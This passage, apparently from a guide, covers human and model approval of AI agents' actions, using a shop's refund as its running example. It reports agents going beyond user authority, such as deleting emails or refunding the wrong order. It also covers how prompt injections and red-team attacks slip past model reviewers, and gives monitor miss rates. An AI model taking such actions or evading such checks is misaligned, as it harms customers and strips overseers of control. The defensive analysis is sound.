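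Blocking is safe for a database deletion but less safe for a refund, because the customer may be owed the money. Waiting seven days uses up half of the 14 days that EU law often allows for repayment. When a refund request expires, the software should keep the money where it is and pass the case to someone else, without recording a refusal. But a held notice to end a tenancy can lapse if the tenant never approves it, because they could lose their home if an unwanted notice were sent.

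An approval needs its own, shorter time limit. If the payment system is down for three days after an employee approves a refund, the employee should review the refund again before the money goes out.

### Standing approvals

Many approval screens offer an "always allow" button. An employee who clicks it on a $12 refund could also be allowing a $1,200 refund next week. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations, but only when each one covers a specific command, resource or set of arguments and someone can revoke it. It says companies should never approve all future operations of a type without limiting the arguments. The riskiest operations should be ineligible for standing approval, or staff should have to reconfirm the approval at set intervals.

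Software can also apply an approval more broadly than the person intended. When a user approved one web address "for this session" without naming the site, Microsoft's agent software used to treat this as approval for the whole website. Since version 1.25.0, released in November 2026, it has treated that choice as approval for a single request.

If employees keep approving the same kind of refund, the shop should write a rule for it, with an amount limit and a daily cap. Several people can discuss the rule and test it on old cases before it takes effect, whereas a click on "always allow" takes effect immediately.

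### The customer, the employee and the supervisor

Nannini and colleagues distinguish permission (whether an action may happen) from authority (whether the right person has made an informed decision about it). Three kinds of people might approve a refund, and each knows something different.

| Approver | Can vouch that | Can't vouch that | Has to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | She wants this refund, for this order | The shop owes it to her | The item, the amount, the destination and anything she gives up, such as a replacement |
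| Employee | The case fits the shop's policy or deserves an exception | She would choose a refund over a replacement | The exact call, the rule that held it, the courier's record, her own words and her earlier claims |
| Supervisor | The shop accepts a payment of this size | Any facts that neither reviewer checked are true | Everything the employee saw, the employee's decision and the total refunded recently |

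For the missing parcel, the customer should confirm the refund before an employee reviews it, so that no employee spends time on a refund she doesn't want. She should confirm with a button on the shop's own page, because if she types "yes" in the chat, the model has to work out which proposal she meant. Her confirmation doesn't show that the refund is justified, since a thief would confirm it too. A change of email address still needs the code sent to the old address.

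With a personal agent, the user is often the only approver. A tenant whose agent drafts a notice to the landlord has to see the recipient and the full text, because no employee will check it afterwards.

AWS and OpenAI differ on how much a reviewer should see. AWS recommends saving the agent's full reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences, and highlighting the main points. OpenAI, in its cybersecurity advice, recommends showing the exact action and only the context needed to judge it. For refunds, the shorter version seems better as the first screen, with a link to the rest. The agent may repeat a thief's story more convincingly than the thief told it, so the courier's record should come first. Nannini and colleagues add that oversight should cover what happens if nobody acts, which for a refund means the date by which the shop has to pay.

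Code should choose the reviewer. AWS warns against leaving this to a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent, since a planted message could cause it to rate a request as low-risk. A shop's code might send refunds of up to $500 to an employee for approval and larger ones to a supervisor. Related refunds have to be added together when applying this limit, as with the agent's own caps.

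A second approval adds protection only if it comes from someone else. Cloudflare's sample code rejects a second approval from the same user ID, but it accepts whatever ID the caller supplies. A real shop should take the ID from the employee's login, because otherwise one person could approve a payment twice by entering a colleague's ID. The supervisor also has to look at the evidence, not only at the employee's approval.

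### Approval in current products

In a May 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues found approval gates in 5 of 59 research papers, 15 of 21 agent products and 4 of 26 security add-ons. The products are mainly coding agents, agents that operate a computer and general platforms for companies, so the findings apply more to developers approving their own agents' commands than to shop employees approving refunds.

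| What one approval covers | Examples from the survey |
|---|---|
| A single command | Claude Code; Cursor; Manus, a general-purpose agent |
| A call to a tool | ChatGPT's Actions feature; LangChain, a toolkit for building agents |
| A whole plan | Devin, a coding agent; ACE, a research design |
| A whole session | GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent |
| Only actions that seem risky | RTBAS, a research design; OpenAI's Codex, approximately |

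Approval prompts most commonly let the reviewer allow the action, refuse it or have the product remember the answer. LangChain also lets the reviewer edit the call, while Devin and Microsoft's software let them attach comments. ChatGPT's Actions and Manus show almost no context by default, and most coding agents show the raw command. Fuller previews exist for file changes and plans, but those approvals are rarer. An employee who saw only `issue_refund(4417, 180, "not received")` would know the amount of the refund but have little basis for approving or refusing it.

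The five papers mostly try to reduce the number of approval requests. IsolateGPT groups related actions into one decision, and ACE asks about the plan once. RTBAS asks only about risky actions. It prevented every targeted attack in its own tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, but Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted RTBAS. Codex is the closest, since it asks only when an action would leave its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs. Anthropic reported that a sandbox reduced approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. The shop can similarly let small refunds to the original card run without approval, because its payment limits already cap the possible loss.

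AutoPermissions predicts the user's decision correctly 85.1% of the time. It would be wrong on about one request in seven, which is too often for it to approve refunds on its own. The fifth paper adds an approval step to OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the 15 products that companies have found human approval more reliable than automated judgement. The count alone doesn't establish this, because companies might also choose approval prompts because they are easy to build and move some of the responsibility to the user. The survey relied on public documentation, so it shows which features exist but not how many users leave them switched on. One researcher classified most of the material, and a second spot-checked the work. Some of the survey is already out of date, as Anthropic now makes review by a model the default in Claude Code.

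### Holding only part of the work

While a refund awaits approval, the agent can continue with actions that don't depend on it. Nannini and colleagues propose that the software trace which planned actions use the result of the held one. Suppose the customer also asks the agent to change the delivery instructions for another order and to email her a confirmation of the refund. The agent can change the delivery instructions immediately, but the email has to wait because it depends on the refund. After the decision, the software checks the waiting actions against current conditions before it runs them.

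This proposal is for high-risk systems under the AI Act, so it doesn't bind the shop, and the paper reports no test of it. But the reason for it applies to the shop too. If each approval stops all the agent's work, the company will be tempted to require fewer approvals.

While an employee considers the refund, the shop should also hold any action that affects the same order or changes the account's contact or payment details, even if it doesn't use the refund's result. Otherwise, a thief could change the email address to redirect the receipt, or the customer could get both a refund and a replacement for the missing parcel.

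It is easier to let an agent handle other requests while a refund awaits approval if the refund has its own workflow. OpenAI's software pauses the agent's run, so a refund held inside the main conversation could delay the other requests. In Cloudflare's expense example, the agent submits the claim to a separate workflow, which waits for the manager. The shop's agent could similarly change the delivery instructions straight away and write to the customer again once an employee had decided on the refund.

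## How well people and models catch harmful actions

Holding the $180 refund for approval only helps if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. In a test with coding agents, more than a thousand human reviewers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, while a model reviewer stopped about nine in ten. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with refunds or account changes, so a shop has to judge how much of this applies to its own staff.

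### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the test in August 2026, when it made automatic review the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for most paying customers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

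The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands the model allowed, so having them check everything it let through would have raised the combined catch rate to 89.6%.

People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's catch rate stayed flat. In the shop's review formula, with its 2% error rate and $2 reviews, that drop would raise the break-even loss from about $590 to $2,000. Tiredness may not explain the whole drop, because the late group may have contained more careless people to begin with. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones, and Anthropic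 doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The study reports how many dangerous commands each reviewer stopped, but not how many harmless ones the testers rejected, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had no data of their own to lose, and someone whose customer database is at stake might read more carefully.

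Shop employees may or may not do better with refunds. Reading a shell command takes technical knowledge, while anyone can see that $1,800 is too much to refund on a $180 order. But a fraudulent refund often looks exactly like an honest one. A shop therefore shouldn't use the 13.6% figure in its budget as a measurement of its own staff. Still, the gap between the person and the model is so wide that these limits probably don't explain all of it.

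### What approval rates leave out

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic thinks many people approve by reflex, which may be true, but the approval rate doesn't show it. If three prompts in 100 deserved rejection, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. OpenAI's model reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and fatigue can't explain that rate. An approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests were bad, so the planted command is better evidence.

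Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and there are far fewer plans than commands, so people seem to read them. The 39% doesn't measure how often people catch harmful plans, because a developer may also reject a plan for being clumsy or too ambitious. Nobody has shown that people who review plans stop more harm than people who review individual commands.

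Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. At some point, 62% had used the mode that skips all permission prompts or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found much the same among its own employees. A sizable minority allowed every command that began with the word `python`, which can do almost anything. Too many prompts therefore weaken a gate, because people read them less carefully and then turn them off.

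### Why attention fades

Approval fatigue is older than AI agents. Wang and colleagues compare permission prompts to web browsers' security warnings and cite research in which users clicked through more than 90% of warnings about a site's certificate. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found lower rates across more than 25 million warnings. Users continued past 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings, a third of Firefox's, and about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing. So whether people heed a warning probably depends partly on its design and on how often such warnings turn out to matter.

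Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people monitored a simulated flight, some with an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice when their instruments, which were always accurate, showed otherwise. JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, describes a fatal example from 2021, in which the automatic throttle on Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 malfunctioned and pilots who were used to relying on it didn't check the engine instruments for several minutes.

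Sending a reviewer fewer requests reduces fatigue more than it reduces automation bias. If the shop's agent gets 98 of every 100 refunds right, an employee who reviews only ten a day still has good reason to expect the next one to be fine.

More recent studies also find that people overlook errors when they supervise AI. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants supervised a computer-using agent. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts at the first task, five of ten at the second and ten of twelve at the third. The errors people missed were small but greatly affected the result. Many participants said they would rather do something else while the agent worked and review its work afterwards, which is probably how a busy employee would use an approval queue.

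Experts whose job is to check can do better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts verified an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct assessments. But noticing an error didn't always change what they did. After seeing the AI's output, they revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases where it was wrong and 17% of those where it was right. A shop should therefore count the wrong refunds its reviewers stop, not the ones they say looked odd.

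### How Anthropic's model reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's model reviewer as it stood in March 2026:

1. Some actions run without review. The agent can read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project because the developer can undo those edits later.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, go to a fast filter. A model answers yes or no without reasoning about it first, and its instructions are to block if in doubt.
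3. If the filter flags an action, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
4. An allowed action runs. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the decision.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. If no person is there to ask, the session ends.

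The two stages keep costs down because most actions pass the fast filter. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some actions that the filter had rightly flagged, so the share of missed actions in a set of 52 real harmful ones rose from 6.6% to 17%. A shop with staff available could instead send everything the filter flags to a person.

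The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action, for instance with a claim that the user had already agreed to it. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, where an attacker would plant instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on the real harmful actions when it also received the explanations and results. It missed the fewest when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

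When the results are withheld, the reviewer can't tell, for example, whether an agent that proposes to cancel a particular job on a shared computer looked up the job's number or made it up. Other software partly compensates by scanning what the agent reads for planted instructions and warning the agent about anything suspicious.

Like CaMeL, this design relies on the user's request being legitimate, so a shop couldn't copy it unchanged. A refund reviewer should treat the customer's messages as claims and compare them with the shop's policy. The reviewer would also need the courier's record, which the shop's software could fetch directly from the database so that the agent can't rephrase it.

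OpenAI's equivalent for its Codex agent, Auto-review, handles only the actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox. OpenAI describes it as having a model answer approval requests in place of a person, without changing the agent's access. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. The reviewer allowed 713 and denied 7. In four of those seven, the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user.

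### Misses and false alarms

In March, Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees and found a false positive rate of 0.4%. It also tested the reviewer on 52 harmful actions from real sessions. In each case the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The reviewer missed 17% of these, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

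In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A developer who writes "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed changes, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A customer who writes "sort out my account" hasn't agreed to a new login address either. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried made the results worse overall.

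Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has since tested the reviewer by inserting invented attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and Apollo tested it again. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The reviewer also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, catching about half of those it had missed before and missing about 2% of those it had caught.

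Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review switched on. This shows very little about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no review. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and no reviewer, compared with 5.83% under Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the test, which left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

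Weeks before Anthropic published these results, the company's Cat Wu said it had "pretty much mitigated every attack", according to the software developer Simon Willison. This claim fits the prompt injection results better than Apollo's results, in which one attack in 14 got through.

Data from live use are consistent with the tester study. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automatic review. This evidence is weaker than the tester study because flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

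OpenAI's reviewer has similar catch rates in the company's own tests. It denied 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent overstepped. It also denied 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running an attacker's code or sending data out, but the rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering. OpenAI says most of the extra misses weren't serious. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers still misled the reviewer into approving commands, and warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

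### One reviewer with very different scores

The first independent test of Anthropic's reviewer gave a far worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer let through about four in five of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. The test used technical maintenance requests that made the user's general aim clear but not the exact targets, such as cancelling "my stale job" when several jobs have similar names.

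| Harmful actions tested | Share that Anthropic's reviewer missed |
|---|---|
| Invented data leaks (March) | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after the improvements (August) | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study (August) | 11% |
| Real actions beyond the user's authority (March) | 17% |
| Actions after ambiguous requests (April) | About four in five |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 real actions were all ones that a person had noticed, so the collection probably missed very subtle ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their reviewer had no access to the results of the agent's searches, so it often could not determine who owned a job. Some of the harmful changes also fell into the class that runs without review, so the reviewer never received them. Even among the actions it did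 examine, it missed most of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked a substantial share of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues say their figure and the 17% aren't comparable. They tested one agent model on invented tasks in April, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. Their result is still a useful warning for a shop, because its agent's mistakes may look more like the ones in their study than like a command that wipes a disk. If a customer has two $180 orders and the agent refunds the wrong one, the mistaken refund looks as ordinary as the correct one would.

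### Harm that the request doesn't show

Sometimes neither a person nor a model can judge an action from its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a standard command for clearing out old files before rebuilding a program. It deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command refers to. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records what changes. A model reviewer reads a short report of the effects, and the software then keeps or discards the changes.

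The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, each paired with a version in which the tool was harmless. Without the report of effects, their reviewer let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked a command in 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the report, those rates fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. They also ran Claude Code's automatic review on the same tasks, and 62.7% ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced it. Both the agent and the reviewer in that comparison used other companies' models, so the 62.7% doesn't measure how the product performs for customers.

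The shop can't try out a refund or an email and then take it back, but it can calculate most of the consequences in advance and show them on the approval screen. For a change of email address, for example, the screen could warn that the new address will receive password resets.

A reviewer also needs to be able to look things up. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked financial figures drafted by another model, some of which contained planted errors. When it could look up only one line of a company's accounts, it caught a third of the errors, about twice as many as it would have caught by choosing a line at random. A shop that saves money by showing its model reviewer only the refund is likely to have a similar problem.

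### Benefit payments and debt claims

The closest research on payments concerns public benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags suspicious payments in the US food assistance programme and staff correct them. It assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, so it doesn't measure how well people review payments. If staff corrected only 60%, 17 jurisdictions would meet the programme's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 24 would if they also continued ordinary reviews. This is a reason to keep checking some payments the AI doesn't flag.

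When someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, a court can rule against them by default, but it should first check that the claim meets certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people made these decisions either alone or with an AI assistant that gave citations. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average, and faster on most requirements. For a disputed refund, a similar assistant could find the courier's delivery photo and the customer's earlier claims and put links to them beside the request for the reviewer.

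### The reviewer as a liability sponge

A critic could object that a human reviewer exists mainly to take the blame. JOLT Digest uses the terms "liability sponge" and "moral crumple zone" for this. The person nearest to an automated system absorbs the responsibility for its failure, however little control they had, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An employee who approves 400 refunds a day can't investigate each one, but when one turns out to be fraudulent, the record shows that she approved it.

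*Leiden University's Human in the loop* (2026) summarises a related objection from Melanie Fink, a legal scholar at Leiden. She argues that civil servants who sign off decisions prepared by AI may be formally accountable without the time or understanding to influence the outcome, which sets them up for failure. Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly argues that Article 14 of the AI Act presumes overseers have almost superhuman abilities, when in practice they can easily become rubber stampers.

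The tester study supports this objection. If people catch one dangerous action in seven, requiring someone to approve every action would produce many approvals without preventing much harm. But the objection applies to reviewers who can't do the job they are given, and Fink doesn't conclude that companies should remove people altogether. She argues that people are poor at double-checking a system's accuracy but good at listening to those affected by a decision, who are entitled to be heard. On that view, the shop's employees should decide appeals from customers whose refunds the agent refused, and spend less time confirming refunds the agent proposes.

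Wang and colleagues give a different reason to keep people involved. No model can recover information that the user never provided, such as which of two jobs she meant, so sometimes the agent has to ask her. They add that planted text which fools an agent may also fool the model that checks it. Anthropic's results weaken this second point somewhat, at least for a checking model that never sees the planted text, but they don't weaken the case for asking the user.

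### Designing reviews that people can do

People seem to engage more with a plan than with a stream of prompts, so a shop should ask employees for fewer, larger decisions. Code can handle the cases that can be decided from the records, and the shop can group the rest. If 30 customers report the same faulty lamp, an employee can investigate the fault once and decide on all 30 refunds together. The screen should still list every amount and recipient, because one careless click would pay all of them.

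A model can do the first round of reviewing. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 refunds and 200 of them are wrong. At the error rates from Anthropic's March tests, the model would flag 166 of the wrong refunds and about 39 good ones. An employee would then review 205 requests, most of them wrong, instead of all 10,000. The other 34 wrong refunds would go through. These rates come from coding, so a shop would have to measure the model's error rates on its own refunds.

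This arrangement can fail if the employee trusts the agent more than the model that flagged the refund. If she caught only 13.6% of the wrong refunds that the model flagged, the same rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands, the shop would stop 23 of the 200. It would stop far more if the model simply refused every refund it flagged. She would probably do better than the testers, since she would know that the model had already flagged each request. The shop can help by showing her why the model flagged the refund and asking her for a reason whenever she overrules it.

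To measure how well its reviewers do, the shop can copy the vendor's method and plant test cases. Each month it could add 50 invented refunds that break its policy, spread through the day, and use software to block any payment. If the reviewers caught 30 of them, their catch rate would be 60%, give or take about 13 percentage points. Comparing the first and last hour of a shift would show whether attention fades, and whether shorter shifts help. The planted cases may also keep reviewers attentive, because they would see violations more often. The shop should tell reviewers about the tests and use the results to change the workload before it blames anyone. If it measures a low catch rate and leaves the job unchanged, it can't fairly hold the reviewer responsible for the next miss.

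The same test works on a model reviewer, and the shop should repeat it whenever the model changes. The test should include ordinary-looking mistakes as well as obvious fraud, because Anthropic's reviewer did well on clearly dangerous commands but badly on ambiguous requests.

### Automatic review outside coding

Automatic review is spreading to work for which nobody has published such results. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code use it by default on every plan. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would also become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Companies on the Enterprise plan get notice before their default changes.

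Anthropic says its test data apply specifically to Claude Code, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Outside coding, the reviewer may have to judge emails and bookings, where the danger is often harder to see than in a command that deletes a database. For example, a tenant's polite notice to her landlord doesn't look destructive, and only she knows whether she meant to send it.

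## Records, tests and voluntary standards

A shop employee who approves 40 refunds a day won't remember a $180 one when the customer disputes it three months later. The shop can show that someone checked the refund only if its software recorded the check at the time. These records also let the shop test new rules on old cases and estimate how many mistakes its checks miss.

### A record of the $180 refund

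AWS recommends logging who reviewed each request, when the software notified them, when they answered, what they decided and whether anyone escalated it. A refund record also needs the rule that held the call, the facts the rule used and what happened to the money. This invented record is for the parcel that the courier marked as delivered but the customer says never came:

```
request         R-2093
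proposed call   issue_refund(4417, 180, "not received")
proposed by     support agent, release 12, 3 November, 14:02
customer        confirmed on the shop's own page, 14:03
rule            lost parcels, version 7: ASK
facts           courier status "delivered", read at 14:02
reviewer        employee 27, notified 14:03, opened 15:10
screen          the call, the courier's photo, the customer's
                message, no earlier claims (copy saved)
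decision        approved 15:14, "Photo shows a different door."
second check    15:14, nothing had changed
payment         $180 to the original card, key R-2093-1,
                accepted 15:14
message         confirmation sent to the customer, 15:15
```

By the time someone complains, the shop may be using version 9 of the rule, and the courier may have corrected the delivery status. The saved copy of the screen shows what the employee could have known at the time. If the software stored only a link to the courier's page, the record might later show information the employee never saw.

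The time when the employee opened the request also matters. Without it, this review would appear to have taken 71 minutes instead of four, and someone who approved the refund three seconds after opening the request would look just as careful.

These records are reliable only if the agent has its own login. *Agent Identity Protocol* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, points out that when an agent uses a person's account, the logs attribute its actions to that person. Investigators then can't tell which of the two acted.

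A saved copy of the agent's reasoning can help a developer find a fault, but the shop shouldn't give it to a customer as the explanation for a decision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

Refunds that the rule allows or denies automatically need the same record, except for the reviewer. IMDA recommends making it impossible to delete records of failures. One method is to put a fingerprint of each entry into the next one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone outside the team should hold a copy of the latest fingerprint, because otherwise an insider could rebuild the whole chain. The chain can reveal later tampering, but it can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

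### When the customer complains

Suppose the employee had rejected the refund because the courier had a delivery photo. The customer objects, and a second employee opens the record and sees that the door in the photo isn't hers. He can reverse the decision in a minute. If the record contained only the word "rejected", he would have to investigate again or, more likely, would repeat the refusal.

The customer has to know what happened before she can complain. EU law already requires the shop to disclose in its chat that she is dealing with an agent. IMDA recommends this disclosure too, along with explaining what the agent may do and naming a human contact. The shop's refusal message should therefore give the reason, the reference number, whether an agent or an employee decided, and a way to reach someone who can change the decision.

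Some victims never see the chat. If a thief changes the email address on an account, the account holder may be locked out, so the warning sent to her old address has to let her complain without logging in. A landlord who receives a notice from an AI agent also needs a way to contact the tenant directly.

The person who handles the complaint must be able to pay the refund or restore the address, and preferably should not have made the first decision. An employee who can only return the case to the same queue adds delay and offers little remedy.

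IMDA also suggests asking users to double-check all the information an agent provides. That is reasonable for an employee who knows the business, but a customer usually can't check whether the shop has applied its policy correctly. The tribunal in *Moffatt* didn't expect a passenger to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the airline's website.

### The privacy cost of good records

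The refund log contains what the customer bought and wrote, a photo of someone's front door and perhaps an employee's suspicion of fraud. It also shows how fast each employee works. A thief who broke into the log would find all of this information together.

A complete log also preserves details that the agent should never have used. IMDA describes tests it ran with Google and other Singapore agencies on an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. The log held more of the same data, but it was useful for correcting the problem because the agent's recorded reasoning helped the testers find the cause.

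Undeletable records conflict with the GDPR's requirement to keep personal data no longer than necessary. The shop can reduce the conflict by storing the customer's details separately and deleting them once the period for claims has passed. The permanent log would keep the reference number, rule version, verdict, amount and a fingerprint of the deleted details. The software should mix random text into the details before computing the fingerprint, and delete that text along with them. Otherwise someone could guess an address and check whether the fingerprint matched.

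### Testing before launch

The shop can first run the agent on real requests without letting it execute anything. Staff serve customers as usual while the software records the calls the agent would have made. Suppose the agent and the staff disagree about 60 of 2,000 refund requests. A senior employee reviews those 60 and finds that the agent was wrong in 25, the staff were wrong in 20 and either answer was acceptable in 15. The shop can now compare the agent with its staff, but the agent may have made more than 25 errors, since nobody checked for requests where both made the same mistake.

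This method works best for the first action in a conversation. If the agent proposes a refund that isn't issued, everything it does next depends on a made-up result. The customer also never answers the agent's messages.

Old cases are better for testing a new rule. If the shop wants to treat a parcel as lost after 21 days without news, it can run that rule on last year's requests and list every verdict that changes. The test needs the facts as they stood at the time, which is another reason to save them. When the test involves a language model, IMDA recommends running each case several times and with small variations, because the answers can differ. Old cases can't show how the agent would handle a trick that nobody had tried yet.

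Testers should also try to get past the controls. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal assistant at City Developments, a Singapore property company. The testers logged in to restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about data those accounts weren't allowed to see, and compared the answers with what authorised accounts received. The shop could do the same by logging in as one customer and trying to get another's order history.

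Software can check for missing approval gates. An example check from LatticeFlow lists an agent's tools and flags any active tool that neither requires approval nor appears on a list of permitted exceptions. This would catch a `close_account` tool that a developer had added without a gate. It wouldn't catch a stray credential like the one the agent found at PocketOS, because it only checks tools.

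A gradual launch limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first gave coding assistants to its own employees, for low-risk systems only and without connections to outside tool servers. The shop might start with refunds under $20.

Later changes need tests too. IMDA suggests a lighter review for small changes to a prompt than for a new model. But a small edit can have a large effect, as with the badly worded telecoms rule about roaming. Replaying old cases is easy enough to do after either kind of change.

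### Sampling the actions nobody reviewed

After launch, the shop should examine some of the refunds that ran without review. Suppose the agent pays 9,000 refunds under $50 and 1,000 larger ones in a month, and an employee examines 100 of each, chosen at random. She finds one wrong small refund and five wrong large ones. The estimated total is:

9,000 × 1/100 + 1,000 × 5/100 = 90 + 50 = 140

That is 1.4% of all refunds. Dividing the six errors by the 200 refunds she examined would give 3%, which is too high because large refunds make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the payments. The estimate is still rough because, with one error in 100, the true error rate for small refunds could plausibly be from almost zero to about 5%.

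Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent for its own IT support. The agent resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of these every two weeks. Engineers approve its actions on another 30%, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos puts password resets in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. That may be reasonable for its own staff, but resets made through Instagram's faulty links were not fully reversible. A fortnightly audit might have exposed that flaw sooner, but only if the auditor had compared the email addresses.

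### Stopping the agent automatically

Some failures happen too fast for a fortnightly audit to catch, so the shop also needs software that stops the agent when errors accumulate. If the software stops the agent after five errors in a row, an agent that fails half the time would make 62 calls on average before being stopped. A rule that stops the agent after ten errors in its last 50 calls would stop the same agent after about 20.

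False alarms should be rare. If 2% of calls normally fail, and they fail independently, the chance of ten or more errors in 50 calls is less than one in ten million. Real errors come in clusters, for instance when the courier's system goes down, so false alarms would be more common than that. The shop should also count errors separately for each customer, or a prankster could shut down the refund desk by making impossible requests.

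Neither rule catches a fraud that succeeds, so the shop also needs to limit the number of calls, as well as capping money. AWS warns against treating such limits only as a way to control costs. Without them, a runaway loop or a planted instruction can do damage before anyone has time to respond.

When the software stops the agent, it should hold pending refunds and pass customers to staff. Only a person should be able to restart the agent. The shop should trigger a shutdown as a test before launch, because an untested one may fail when it is first needed.

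### Four measures that can mislead

No single number shows whether the controls work. Each of these measures can look good for a bad reason:

| Measure | Calculation | Good reason for a low figure | Bad reason for a low figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Held calls that reviewers reject or change ÷ held calls they decide | The agent proposes sound refunds | Reviewers approve everything |
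| Review time | Median time from opening a request to deciding it | The screen shows the right facts | Reviewers don't read it |
| Reversal rate | Decisions reversed after a complaint ÷ all decisions | The shop makes few mistakes | Customers don't know how to complain |
| Sampled error rate | Estimated wrong actions ÷ all unreviewed actions | The rules work | The auditor relies on the same faulty records as the rules |

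IMDA recommends tracking override rates and response times, and treats low values as possible signs of inattention. A low override rate can also mean that few refunds were wrong, and the shop can tell the difference by having someone re-examine approved refunds. Suppose reviewers decide 1,000 held refunds and rightly reject 20, an override rate of 2%. If an audit of 200 approved refunds finds one that is wrong, about five of the 980 approved refunds were wrong, so the reviewers caught roughly 80% of the bad ones. If the audit finds 20, about 98 were wrong and the reviewers caught only 17%.

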